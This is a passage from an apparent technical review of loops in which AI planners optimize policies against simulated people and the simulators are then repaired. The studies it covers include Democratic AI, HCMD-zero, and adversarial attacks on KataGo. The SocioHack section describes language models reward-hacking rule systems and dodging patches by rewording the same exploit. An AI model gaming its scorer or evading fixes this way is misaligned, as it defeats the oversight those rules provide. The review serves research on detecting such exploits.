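The guarantees above depend on assumptions that groups of real people may not meet. Researchers at Google DeepMind have run three loops in which people played a small game for money and a planner searched for a better way to share out funds. In each loop, the researchers added games played under the planner's policies to the agent model's data and refitted the simulated players, without first checking whether a policy was an exploit or tracing it to a particular fault. A fourth study, from another group, ran for many more rounds, but it patched rules and left its simulator unchanged.

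### Democratic AI

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used an investment game for four players. On each of ten turns, every player receives some coins, keeps part of them and puts the rest into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a policy then divides it among the players. One player always receives 10 coins per turn. The other three receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the group.

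If the policy divides the fund equally, a contributed coin becomes 1.6 coins, but the contributor gets back only 0.4. The group does best when everyone contributes, yet each player gains by holding back, and contributions decline over the game. The researchers compared their planner's policy with this rule and two others:

- Strict egalitarian: everyone receives an equal share.
- Libertarian: each player receives 1.6 times their own contribution.
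- Liberal egalitarian: shares depend on the fraction of their coins that players contribute, so giving 1 coin out of 2 earns as much as giving 5 out of 10.

The third rule helps poorer players but gives the richest one little reason to contribute. Suppose the richest player has 10 coins and the others have 2 each. If everyone contributes everything, the fund grows to 25.6 and each player receives 6.4. The richest player would do better by keeping the 10 coins. The fund would then be only 9.6, and the others would receive 3.2 each.

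The researchers built the agent model by training neural networks on recorded games to predict how much a player would contribute next. In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much they received relative to their starting coins, so the simulated players voted on that basis. The planner, another neural network, learned to divide the fund to win simulated votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. New groups of people then played under the planner's policy and a rival policy, and voted for the one they wanted to play again. Their games could be added to the data for the next round.

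Koster and colleagues say they iterated this procedure, but they don't report the number of rounds or compare the successive policies, so their study shows what the loop produced but not what each round added. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), describes a training set of 4,809 games, some of them played under earlier versions of the planner's policy. People also played under an earlier version in Experiment 1, but the researchers left out that version's results.

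The final policy rewards players for the fraction of their coins they contribute, like the liberal egalitarian rule, but pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. It won more votes than all three rivals in Experiment 2:

| Rival policy | Votes for the planner's policy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 60.8% |
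| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 54.5% |

The liberal egalitarian rule won a simulated tournament among many possible rules, which correctly predicted that it would come closest to beating the planner with real people. In the most unequal groups, the planner's policy got 47.4% of the vote against it and had no reliable lead. The preprint also shows that simulated and real players contributed in similar patterns under the same policies, including the planner's.

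### The planner that neglected the richest player

In Experiment 3, the researchers tested whether the planner needed data about people at all. They trained a second planner with simulated players who try to maximize their own earnings, and kept everything else the same.

In the preprint, each "rational" player starts by contributing a random share of their coins, half on average. After every turn, they change their contribution in whichever direction would raise their immediate earnings if everyone else contributed the same as before. They know exactly how the policy divides the fund. They vote by the same rule as the networks trained on human data, so the two agent models differ only in how players contribute.

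When players had unequal endowments, the second planner learned to pay mainly the three poorer players, who have three of the four votes. This strategy failed with real people, even in the most unequal groups. The richest player quickly stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and the poorer players lost out too. Of 736 participants, 421 (57.2%) preferred the planner trained on human data. When everyone received 10 coins, the two planners were about equally popular, with 71 of 148 votes (47.9%) going to the one trained on human data, which implies that it won 59.5% in the unequal groups.

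This looks like an exploit. The two planners had the same design, objective and voting rule, so their policies must differ because the simulated players contributed differently. The objective rewarded both planners for favouring the majority, but only the planner trained on rational players neglected the richest player so severely.

One possible error is that the rational players consider only small changes. Suppose a policy pays the richest player nothing for the first 5 coins contributed and 1.2 coins for each further one. Contributing 6 coins leaves the player with 5.2, and contributing 7 leaves 5.4. A simulated player who starts at 6 will therefore keep raising the contribution until it reaches 10, which leaves 6. The simulated player never tries contributing nothing, which would leave 10, though a real person probably would. The experiment doesn't show whether the planner exploited this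 weakness.

Experiment 3 asked people to choose between two planners' policies, so it also doesn't measure the value gap. Measuring that would require comparing the votes a policy gets from rational players with the votes it gets from real people against the same rival. The neglect of the richest player is therefore probably an exploit, but nobody has fully confirmed it.

No one used the result to repair the rational players, because the researchers already had a better agent model. But the experiment shows how a modeler could miss such an error. In groups with equal endowments, the rational players led to a policy that people liked just as much, so a modeler who tested only those groups would have found nothing wrong.

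### HCMD-zero: a loop with a stopping rule

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, ran a loop on nearly the same game and reported how it developed over successive rounds. Their planner starts with a random policy and competes for votes against copies of itself, so it doesn't need a rival policy to train against. Each round has four steps:

1. New groups of four people play two games under the current policy and vote for the one they preferred. The policy is the same in both games, so any difference comes from how people happen to play.
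2. The researchers refit the simulated players' contributions and votes to the data from all rounds so far.
3. The planner updates its policy 2,000 times to win more of the simulated players' votes.
4. Every version of the policy competes with every other in simulated elections, each repeated 100 times. If the latest versions no longer win, or win by only a negligible margin, the loop stops.

More updates in the third step could take the policy further from anything people had played, where the simulated players are less reliable, but fewer would mean more rounds of data collection.

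The loop stopped after seven rounds, in which 414 groups played 1,242 games. In the simulated elections, later versions won more votes against earlier ones, but the improvements shrank until the researchers judged that the loop had converged.

This criterion tests only one of the three meanings of convergence, whether the planner settles. It can't detect a value gap because the voters in the simulated elections are the same simulated players the planner trained on. It also can't show that the planner has found the best policy, since it compares only versions the planner has already produced.

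Votes can level off while the policy keeps changing, so stable votes don't mean the policy has settled. In one situation, where the richest player contributed nothing and the others, who had 8 coins each, contributed only 2, the richest player's share of the fund fell from about 17% in round 4 to 6.1% in round 7. The planner also made 10,000 updates in the last round, five times as many as before, and nobody played under the resulting policy until the final evaluation.

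In that evaluation, the policy won 54.3% of people's votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p just under 0.06). The researchers tested only the final policy with people against an outside rival, so they showed the steady improvement from round to round only in simulation.

The loop also provides evidence about whether people's behaviour changes with the policy. When simulated players predicted contributions in round 4, the error measure was 23.3% higher for players from round 2, and 13.8% higher for players from round 3, than for players from round 4. Balaguer and colleagues interpret this as a shift in behaviour caused by the changing policy, which would support refitting the simulated players in every round.

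Part of the difference probably has other causes. The round 4 players had trained on the games used in the comparison, which gave them an advantage. The researchers enlarged the networks in that round, and larger networks could have predicted better even if people's behaviour hadn't changed. The improvement from round 2 to round 3 isn't due to larger networks, but it could come from more data of any kind.

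HCMD-zero's final policy resembles Democratic AI's, although HCMD-zero used about a quarter as many games. The two loops had different starting points and rivals, so the similarity suggests that the final policy doesn't depend much on where the planner starts. HCMD-zero may have needed fewer games partly because its data were more relevant. Only about a third of the games used to develop Democratic AI had starting coins that matched a condition in its final tests, and many of the others used combinations such as 10, 5, 4 and 3.

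Balaguer and colleagues warn that their method is suitable only where it is safe to collect data under unfinished policies. The first groups in their loop played under a random policy, which no government could try with a tax system. For real problems, they suggest restricting the available policies in advance, for instance by starting from a policy trained on simulated data.

### The common-pool study: what did retraining gain?

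In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used a game in which a common pool carries over from turn to turn. The pool starts full, with 200 units. On each turn, the planner divides some or all of it among four players, who return part of what they receive and keep the rest. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can never exceed 200 units and can't recover once it is empty. The planner tries to maximize the total that players keep over 40 turns.

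Players can sustain the pool by returning about 71% of what they receive. If the planner always divides it equally, players can rely on others to refill it, and it usually runs out. If the planner divides it in proportion to each player's last return, anyone who returns nothing receives nothing on the next turn, so they have nothing to return and are permanently excluded.

The loop began with 303 games played under random or hand-written policies. The researchers used these games to train a prototype planner, then collected 234 more under its policies. They trained neural networks ("clones") to imitate the players in all 537 games, then used the clones to train a new planner, M1.

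In Experiment 1, M1 left players with about 150% more than the best hand-written policy did, and with less inequality. For every policy, the researchers compared clones with people on how much players kept, how unequally they shared it, how many remained active and how long the pool lasted. The results largely overlapped, including under M1, which was not represented in the clones' training data. This comparison of distributions was visual, but it is the closest any of the four studies came to measuring the value gap directly, and the gap appears to have been small.

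The match covers only the 40 turns that people played. The clones predicted that games under M1 would last an average of 271 turns, so the experiment couldn't test most of the predicted game.

Koster and colleagues then studied M1's policy and wrote a simpler rule that imitates it. The rule mixes equal and proportional shares, with the weight on equal shares given by

w = (pool size / 200)²²

When the pool is full, the rule gives everyone the same amount. The weight on equal shares falls to 0.32 at 190 units and 0.10 at 180, so a slightly depleted pool goes mainly to people who return a lot. In simulations with the clones, the rule performed about as well as M1. Experiment 2 confirmed this with people, even though the clones had never trained on games under the rule. Players under the rule kept about as much as players under M1 and shared it more equally.

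For the next round, the researchers trained new clones on 990 games, including those from Experiments 1 and 2, and used the clones to train another planner, M2. In Experiment 3, 80 groups played under M2 and 80 under the simple rule. M2 left players with more in total (z = 2.35, p < 0.05) but also produced much more inequality (z = 5.64, p < 0.001). Players preferred the simple rule, which they rated fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation.

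Since M1 had only matched the simple rule, M2's lead suggests that retraining made the planner better at its objective. But no experiment compared M1 and M2 directly. M1 might have had a similar lead that Experiment 2 was too small to detect, since it had 40 groups per policy and Experiment 3 had 80. The researchers also used larger networks for the new clones and changed the size of the planner's memory, so any improvement may not be due to the new data alone.

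The clones had roughly predicted the rise in inequality, so it doesn't point to an error in them. M2's objective counted only the total, so the planner could increase the total at the expense of equality. Changing the objective could prevent this in a way that making the clones more accurate would not.

The players' preference is harder to attribute to the policies themselves. People who played under the simple rule received an explanation of how it worked, while those who played under M2 learned only that the manager of the pool wanted everyone to make as much money as possible. These instructions could explain some of the difference in how fair or understandable the policies seemed.

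Experiment 4 shows that an accurate agent model may need updating even if the policy stays the same. Groups played three consecutive games under either M2 or the proportional policy. The amount players kept rose from the first game to the third under M2 and fell under the proportional policy. A modeler who relied on the first games would have underestimated M2's advantage with experienced players. Here the change helped the planner, but people could also learn to get around a policy.

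### SocioHack: patching the rules for 100 rounds

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied a different kind of repair. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 recreate real regulations as they stood before officials closed known loopholes. A language model reads the rules and the scoring system, then writes a plan aimed at a high score. A second language model identifies the plan's actions, simulates their consequences and calculates the score. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring plans more likely.

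One environment rewards an airline passenger for reaching a destination cheaply. A plan might be to buy a ticket for a longer journey that stops at the real destination and skip the last flight, because such tickets sometimes cost less. When a plan exploits a loophole, the second model writes a patch, an extra rule intended to close it. The first model is given the patch in the next round, and plans that violate it get no reward.

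The optimizer in SocioHack acts as someone living under the rules, rather than as a planner who chooses them. The patches change those rules and leave the simulator fixed, so the study provides evidence about loops of searching and patching, but can't show whether repairing an agent model makes it more accurate.

In the main experiment, which lasted ten rounds, the plans covered 61% of the amendments that officials had made to the 32 real regulations. Liu and colleagues then continued for 100 rounds in five of these environments:

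| Environment | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the best score | Plans passing in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

Averaged over the five environments, scores levelled off early, but the number of loopholes kept growing through all 100 rounds. Many patches blocked the wording of a plan without removing the mechanism behind it. In the drug-patent and credit-card environments, later plans adapted to the patches' wording but kept the same basic exploit. For example, if a patch banned buying gift cards to earn reward points, a plan could switch to prepaid vouchers.

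This resembles the theoretical example in which each repair removes only the latest violation and the model never becomes safe. Liu and colleagues conclude that the process doesn't converge, because new patches keep redirecting the search towards subtler loopholes.

Their results can also be read more favourably. In three of the five environments, no plan after round 12 beat the earlier record, so patching may have limited what the optimizer could gain. In four environments, no plan passed in the last round, although one round contains too few plans to show that the search had run out of loopholes. The growing count may also exaggerate the number of separate faults, because some of the 219 loopholes may be old mechanisms described in new words.

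### Did the plans exploit the rules or the simulator?

A high score in SocioHack could come from a weakness in the rules or from a quirk of the language model that calculates the score. To investigate this, Liu and colleagues collected 441 pairs of plans. Both plans in a pair were written in response to the same instructions, but only one had earned a positive score. They asked the model that writes the plans which one would score higher, then asked again with the order reversed.

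The model chose correctly 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. It was right in 66.0% of cases when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so it tended to pick the first plan. The researchers take this as evidence that the plans target the rules and not the simulator's preferences.

The test is weaker than it seems because an optimizer can exploit an error without being able to identify it, as the planner in the tax example does. Reinforcement learning could also reward a model for exploiting quirks of the simulator, even if the model can't predict those quirks when asked.

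In a more direct check of one part of the simulator, human annotators judged its interpretation of the actions in a plan to be reasonable in 89.8% of their ratings, and in 85.9% for plans in which it recorded at least one action. This check doesn't cover the simulated consequences of those actions, which may be wrong even when the interpretation is reasonable.

The match with real amendments is better evidence that the plans revealed faults in the rules. In the main experiment, 91% of the plans matched an amendment that officials had made. But the model's original training data may have included descriptions of some of these loopholes. The same language model also ran the simulation, wrote the patches and judged the matches, although its judgments agreed with human ones in 93 of 100 sampled cases. Liu and colleagues describe their results as evidence for a mechanism, and say the results don't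 measure real economic damage.

### How far did each loop converge?

The four loops differ in what the researchers repaired and in which kind of convergence they could observe.

| Loop | What changed between rounds | Data | Rounds | Planner settles? | Value gap closes? | Best policy found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment game, Koster and colleagues | Simulated players | 4,809 human games | Several, number not given | Not reported | Similar contributions, gap in votes not reported | Unknown, but won against three rivals overall |
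| Investment game, Balaguer and colleagues | Simulated players | 1,242 human games | 7 | Yes, in simulated votes | Not measured | Unknown, with a narrow lead over one rival |
| Common pool, Koster and colleagues | Simulated players | 537 human games, then 990 | 3 planners, including a prototype | Not tested | Nearly, judging by plots | Unknown, but M2 beat the simple rule on its objective |
| Rule patching, Liu and colleagues | Rules | Simulated plans only | 100 | No, new loopholes kept appearing | No real outcomes to compare | Unknown |

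Of these loops, only HCMD-zero included a formal test of whether the planner had settled, and that test used simulated voters. The common-pool study has the best evidence of a small value gap, but its planner was still changing in the last round. A modeler who wanted both results from one loop would have to run it until the policy stopped changing, then compare the policy's simulated outcomes with its real outcomes in a new group of participants.

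None of the studies could show that its planner had found the best policy. In the investment game, the possible policies included every way of turning four players' contributions into four shares, and people voted on only a few of them. Beating a strong rival is useful evidence, especially when the researchers chose that rival by searching for the strongest one, but it can't rule out a better policy that the simulated players would have voted against.

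The studies with people also lack a comparison that would show whether the planner helped find errors. The researchers could have collected equal numbers of games under the planner's policies and under randomly chosen ones, then refitted one copy of the agent model on each set. If the copy fitted on the planner's games had better predicted behaviour under new policies, that would have shown that the planner's policies produced more informative data. Without that comparison, the improvements may have come just from having more games.

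## Does repair fit the simulated people to one planner?

Overfitting to one planner can leave the agent model inaccurate under other planners' policies, or even make it less accurate under them. This overfitting can come from the data used for repair, from simulated people who learn alongside the planner, or from how the modeler decides when to stop repairing.

### Data from one planner's policies

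If a planner proposes only high tax rates, the modeler learns a lot about high rates and nothing about low ones.

One version of the tax loop, with the line's steepness fixed at 59.8, settled at a rate of 0.78 with no value gap. Suppose two other planners now use the repaired model. One also maximizes revenue, but the law limits it to rates of 0.50 or less. The other maximizes revenue plus half of take-home pay.

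| Planner | Rate before repair | Value gap before | Rate after repair | Value gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (used for repair) | 0.85 | 10.3 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Revenue, capped at 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −3.6 |
| Revenue plus half of take-home pay | 0.35 | 0.0 | 0.28 | −5.2 |

The original model was almost exactly right for both of the new planners. The repair lowered the whole line to match behaviour at high rates, so the simulated people now earn too little at ordinary rates. The last planner still makes a good choice, with a real outcome of 54.3 compared with a best possible 54.4. However, the model predicts an outcome of only 49.1.

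When repair fits the simulated people to one planner, their fit to older data gets worse while the gap on the planner's latest policy shrinks. At the original rate of 0.30, the repaired line predicts earnings of 75.5, but earnings in the data from before the loop were 83.7.

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) studied a similar effect in a randomized experiment. Workers wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some earned a bonus for each question that a language model answered wrongly, while others wrote questions with no model answering them. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions of each kind.

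Training on questions that had fooled a model called BERT helped with other trick questions. On a set that earlier researchers had collected to fool another model, RoBERTa, it raised RoBERTa's share of exactly correct answers from 12.8% to 21.9%, compared with training on ordinary questions. But when the researchers trained BERT itself and tested it on 12 datasets from other sources, ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of them. These are BERT's results on one of the 12, a set of biomedical questions:

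| Training questions | Correct when trained on these alone | Correct with 23,100 earlier questions added |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 23.5% | 31.7% |
| Random sample of questions written to fool BERT | 30.3% | 34.9% |
| Ordinary questions | 35.1% | 38.8% |

The workers who tried to fool BERT seem to have avoided the topics it handled well. In samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that fooled it.

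The lesson about selecting data probably applies to agent models too, although the effect may differ in size. A modeler who adds only confirmed exploits to the data selects cases as in the top row. Adding every policy the planner proposed, including those that passed the check, is closer to the middle row, which did better here.

### Simulated people who learn alongside the planner

If simulated people learn at the same time as the planner, as in *The AI Economist*, they can learn to expect that planner's usual choices as well as how to respond to a policy. Suppose a planner always raises the investment tax credit after two bad quarters. Simulated firms will learn to stop investing after the first bad quarter and wait for the increase. If a different planner then takes over and never raises the credit, the firms will still wait, and the simulation will show a slump that real firms wouldn't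 cause once they knew the new rules.

To detect this, the modeler can hold a policy fixed and train new simulated people under it from scratch. If the new people behave differently from the old ones, the old ones are probably still responding to the planner's earlier behaviour.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, showed that this kind of learning can transfer very badly. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for serving soup. Computer players that had trained with copies of themselves scored very well together, but their scores fell sharply when the researchers paired them with a model of human play, fitted to recordings that none of them had trained on.

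Computer players trained with a separate model of human play did much better. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly. Training in a varied population of computer players didn't solve the problem, which suggests that several similar planners may not provide enough variety either.

The Overcooked players share one goal, while taxpayers and governments often want different things. Carroll and colleagues argue that the problem is worst in cooperation, where a partner's unexpected move can ruin a joint plan. In a purely competitive game, an opponent's mistake helps the other side. A tax system involves both cooperation and competition, so the size of the loss is hard to predict.

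Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, review research on using neural networks to design auctions, taxes and other social rules. They warn that if the planner and the simulated people adapt at similar speeds, the policy will suit people's earlier behavior, and learning may become unstable. One solution is to train them in nested loops. In the inner loop, a new set of simulated people adapts quickly to the current policy. In the outer loop, the planner improves the policy slowly, over many such sets.

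The review cites a planner trained this way for the game in which players contribute to a shared fund. Its policy encouraged simulated players to contribute, and it also worked with new groups of real people under similar conditions. Using new simulated people for each policy should prevent them from carrying habits from one policy to the next, but it can't correct an unrealistic assumption about how they learn, because every new set would share that assumption.

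### Editing until the results look reasonable

A modeler can also overfit by hand. Suppose the modeler in the tax example thinks a sensible rate is about 0.45, but the planner proposes 0.85. The modeler repeatedly makes the simulated people more sensitive to taxes, keeping their earnings correct at the current rate of 0.30, and reruns the planner. The proposed rate falls with each edit, and the modeler stops when it reaches 0.45.

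The line is then 125.5 − 139.4t, more than twice as steep as the slope in the data around 0.30. It predicts revenue of 28.2 at the chosen rate, where real revenue would be 33.4. The planner now returns the rate the modeler already favored instead of one near 0.67, which would raise 38.5.

The simulated people in a tax model could easily be fitted to one planner. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, the best tax rate can vary from about 20% to about 80%, depending on how strongly the model assumes that incomes respond to taxes. They also cite the original AI Economist study as an example of implausible results, because its tax rates were above 50% at every income level and reached 80% for people on lower incomes. Voters might reject such a policy, but that isn't evidence that the simulated workers respond to it incorrectly.

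The symptom is that every recorded edit follows a surprising result and moves the planner towards what the modeler expected. The edited parameters may also fall outside the range that independent data support, as the steepness does here. A modeler can reduce the risk by requiring evidence about real behaviour before each edit and by also checking some policies that were not surprising.

### When the fit does no harm

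A city might use the same planner every year to set one parking charge, always with the same target for empty spaces. If the agent model predicts drivers' behaviour well at the charges this planner proposes, its errors at other charges may not matter. The city might still miss a better charge because the model wrongly predicts that it would do worse, but it wouldn't be misled about the charge it adopts.

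The same model could fail if the city changed any part of this arrangement:

- **A new objective.** If the city decided to maximize parking revenue, the planner might propose much higher charges, at which the model's drivers had never been checked.
- **A stronger optimizer.** A planner that changes one charge at a time could miss an exploit that requires changing two together. A better search could find it.
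- **A different policy space.** If the planner could also vary charges by the hour, drivers might change when they travel, a response that the model had never needed.

Anyone who uses the model for another purpose, such as forecasting traffic, could also run into errors that the planner never exposed.

### What happened when Go programs were repaired

The longest record of repairing a model against an optimizer comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe, and then captures it. The attacker is otherwise so weak that amateurs can beat it.

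In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding examples of these positions to its training. The resulting versions defended well against the original attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. The number of visits in this table measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Attacker's wins | Visits |
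|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before repair | Original | 97% | 4,096 |
| May 2023 | Original, retrained | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 65% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 91% | 512 |
| May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |

Tseng and colleagues also ran their own training loop for nine rounds. In each round, they trained the Go program against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved program. The program played 18% of its training games against attackers and the rest against itself. The final program usually beat every attacker it had trained against, losing only a few percent of games when it could search enough.

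The researchers then trained a separate attacker without using the intermediate versions of the program. It won 81% of its games against the final program at 512 visits, although training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the repairs had made the program harder to attack. But the last attacker in the original series, after further training against the final program, still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

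Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. The differences looked slight to a human player, but training on earlier versions didn't prepare the program for new ones. Changing the type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either, since a program built on a different type lost 78% of its games to an attacker retrained against it.

Refitting a neural-network agent model to one exploit after another could fail in a similar way. If simulated taxpayers ignore one type of tax shelter, adding data about it may not teach them to look for others. An economist can instead write the general mechanism into the model, for example by letting taxpayers move income wherever the tax is lowest. The Go experiments didn't test this kind of repair.

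The comparison has other limits. A Go attacker trains specifically to make the program lose, so it may find faults that a planner would miss. Go researchers can also run a huge number of games, whereas a modeler may be able to run only a few trials with people.

### Does a more realistic model produce better policies?

A modeler might try to detect overfitting by measuring how closely the simulated people resemble real ones. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) tested whether such measures identify the best human models for training robots.

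The researchers built eight models of highway drivers and six models of a person handing over an object. The driver models included standard traffic formulas, neural networks trained on recorded driving, and two models that moved at random. For each task, they trained a separate robot policy with each human model, repeating the training three times. They then tested every policy against new versions of all the human models for that task, fitted to recordings they hadn't used for training.

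The researchers scored each measure of realism by the model it ranked highest. A score of 0 means this model trained the policy with the best average result across the tests, and a score of 1 means it trained the policy with the worst.

| Measure of realism | Highway driving | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference from people in features such as speed | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Distance between the overall distributions of movements | 0.85 | 1.00 |
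| How densely simulated movements cluster around real ones | Mostly 0.44–0.61 | 0.00–0.02 |

These scores also depended on how the researchers summarized the movements. The second row uses a standard statistical summary, and the third uses features learned by a neural network. With the standard summary, the clustering measure usually led to good choices in both tasks.

Selecting models by the same measure of average differences therefore gave the best model for one task and the worst for the other. In the driving task, the selected model was a neural network whose drivers had a crash rate of 63%, compared with almost zero for the traffic formulas. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult drivers may train a policy to handle more situations. But the random drivers crashed even more often, and policies trained with them were poor, so difficulty alone wasn't enough.

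A policy didn't always do best against the kind of driver it had trained with. The policy trained with one of the traffic formulas earned an average reward of 26.9 against new drivers of the same kind, less than policies trained with five other models earned against those drivers. If a planner fully optimized its policy in an accurate model, no other policy could do better there on average, so the result may reflect the limits of the training or differences between the two fitted versions of the model.

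The study doesn't test overfitting to a planner directly, because all the policies for a task came from the same algorithm and objective. It also took place entirely in simulation. The tests gave every human model equal weight, including the random drivers, so policies that could handle very unrealistic behaviour scored better. The finding that a general realism score is a poor substitute for testing policies still applies here. A modeler also needs accurate forecasts, so even an agent model that leads to good policies may need repair.

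### Reducing the risk

**Repair should use planners with different algorithms and objectives.** One planner could maximize revenue, another welfare and another employment. A gradient-based planner and a genetic algorithm could also find different exploits. The differences need to be large. In Go, a program trained for nine rounds against one series of attackers still had a weakness that a separately trained attacker found easily. In Overcooked, a population of computer players trained together still played badly with people.

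**Keeping data from earlier rounds and from ordinary policies may help.** Tseng and colleagues kept the games from every round in their program's training data, and they think this is why the program could still beat old attackers. In Kaushik and colleagues' biomedical test, adding the earlier questions reduced the disadvantage of the questions that had fooled BERT from 11.6 points to 7.1.

In the tax example, if the modeler uses the line through the original observation at 0.30 and the trial at 0.85, the value gaps for the three planners are −2.7, −1.7 and 2.0. The planner used for repair no longer has a gap of zero, but the largest error is about half as big as before.

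A modeler can't avoid the problem by using only ordinary data. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a paradox in designing policies for people. Finding a good policy requires an accurate model of how people respond, but training that model requires data collected under the policy. The modeler therefore needs that data as well as ordinary data.

**Exploit data should have limited weight.** If a few trials count as much as thousands of ordinary records, refitting may make the model less accurate in common situations, as it did in the pendulum task. There is no general rule for the right weight. KataGo's developer started 0.08% of training games from known attack positions at first and later a few tenths of a percent, while Tseng and colleagues used attackers in 18% of games. Both programs learned to beat known attackers but lost to new ones. A modeler can try several weights and compare the errors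 on policies left out of the fit, both ordinary ones and exploits.

The modeler could withhold a quarter of the confirmed exploits from repair, along with the real outcomes of their trials, and check after each repair whether the model predicts those outcomes. Closely related exploits should all go in either the repair data or the test set, because passing a test on one tax schedule shows very little if the model was repaired on an almost identical one.

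Withheld exploits have two weaknesses. They come from the same planner as the exploits used for repair, so they can show that the model has memorized particular exploits but not that it works for another planner. And if the modeler keeps editing until the model passes, the withheld exploits become part of the repair data and lose their value.

### Testing with an unused planner

A stronger test uses a planner that played no part in repair:

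1. Before the first repair, the modeler chooses a test planner with a different algorithm and objective, and perhaps a different set of allowed policies. Nobody runs it during the loop.
2. When the repairs are finished, the modeler freezes the agent model.
3. The test planner and the repair planner each propose several policies in the frozen model.
4. The modeler tries all the policies on new groups of people, assigned at random, and also includes a few ordinary policies.
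5. For each policy, the modeler calculates the value gap as a percentage of the real outcome, so that planners with different objectives can be compared.

The measure of overfitting is then

average size of the test planner's gaps − average size of the repair planner's gaps

The average should use the absolute size of each gap, since otherwise a model that badly overrates one policy and underrates another could appear accurate. In the first table, the repair planner's gap is zero after repair and the other two planners' gaps are about 10% of the real outcomes, so the measure is about 10 percentage points for each of those two.

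If the gaps are small for both planners, the repairs generalize beyond the planner used for repair, at least to policies like those tested. If the gaps are small only for the repair planner, the model has probably overfitted to that planner. If the gaps are large for both, the model probably needs more repair or a different structure.

The test planner's policies may be harder to predict, so the modeler should also check how well the original agent model predicts them. In the tax example, the original line predicts the outcomes of both new planners' policies to within about 0.5, so the repair made the model worse at predicting them. A planner tends to choose policies that its own model overrates, so for a fair comparison the modeler should also run the test planner in the original model and try the policies it finds there.

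Random variation between groups will produce some gaps even if the model is perfect. If a trial's average outcome has a standard error of s and its errors are normally distributed, a perfect model will have an average gap of about 0.8s. A trial with a standard error of 5% therefore can't show whether a model's gaps are really smaller than about 4%.

The separately trained attacker in Go is a precedent for this test. The closest result with people is from the common-pool study, where the simulated players gave an accurate forecast for the simple rule. But that rule imitated the planner's own policy, so it wasn't an independent test.

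If the modeler uses the results to make further repairs, the test planner becomes a repair planner, and the next test needs a new planner. When trials with people are impossible, an independently built simulator can provide a further, weaker check.

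## How much work does the loop demand of the modeler?

Each round of the loop takes computer time, the modeler's time and usually trial participants' time. Faster computers reduce only part of this.

| Step in a round | Main cost | Does computing power reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the planner | Computer time | Yes |
| Sort duplicates | Reruns of the simulator, then judgment | Partly |
| Judge each find | Time of the modeler and outside experts | Little |
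| Gather real behaviour | Participants, payments and waiting | No |
| Change the agent model | The modeler's time | Partly, if a program can make the edits |
| Rerun old tests | Computer time | Yes |

Planner runs can take little computing time, as they did for World3. A simulator whose people relearn their behaviour under every policy takes much longer, but the modeler can leave it running overnight or rent more machines.

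Duplicates are harder to deal with, because the planner can keep finding the same fault until the modeler repairs it. Shape of Code (2023), a software engineering blog, describes the same problem in fuzzing. Eight fuzzers, most of which ran more than 1,500 times, found 77 distinct mistakes in the program JasPer, and they found some of them repeatedly because nobody fixed any during the experiment.

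A crash usually happens at a particular place in the code, so a computer can group many duplicate crashes automatically. Exploits are harder to group because two tax schedules may differ in every bracket and still exploit the same fault, and one schedule may exploit two faults. Reducing 200 seven-bracket schedules to their essential parts takes up to 5,600 reruns. Someone then has to decide whether two reduced schedules rely on the same mechanism, and what real people might do that the simulated people can't.

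Rerunning old tests protects earlier repairs. After each trial, the modeler stores the policy with its real outcome. After each repair, the modeler checks that the simulator predicts all the stored outcomes. With 12 exploits repaired one at a time, this takes 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 reruns and no new participants. In the tax example, a stored test at the old rate of 0.30 would have exposed the repair that made the model worse at ordinary rates. Stored outcomes can go out of date, though, because people may behave differently after experiencing a policy.

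### The cost of real behaviour

The behavioural games provide the best available measure of how much data the loop requires. In the Democratic AI study, Koster and colleagues used 756 participants in their first experiment, 2,508 in the second and 736 in the third, or 4,000 in all. For a fourth experiment, they trained 61 former players for about an hour each to share out the funds themselves. They built simulated players because training the planner directly on people would have been too expensive and taken too long.

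The HCMD-zero loop involved 414 groups of four people over seven rounds, or about 240 people a round. At the AI Economist study's rates of $5 to $15 a person, payments would come to between $1,200 and $3,600 a round. These games last minutes, but a trial of a real tax would take at least a year and far more money.

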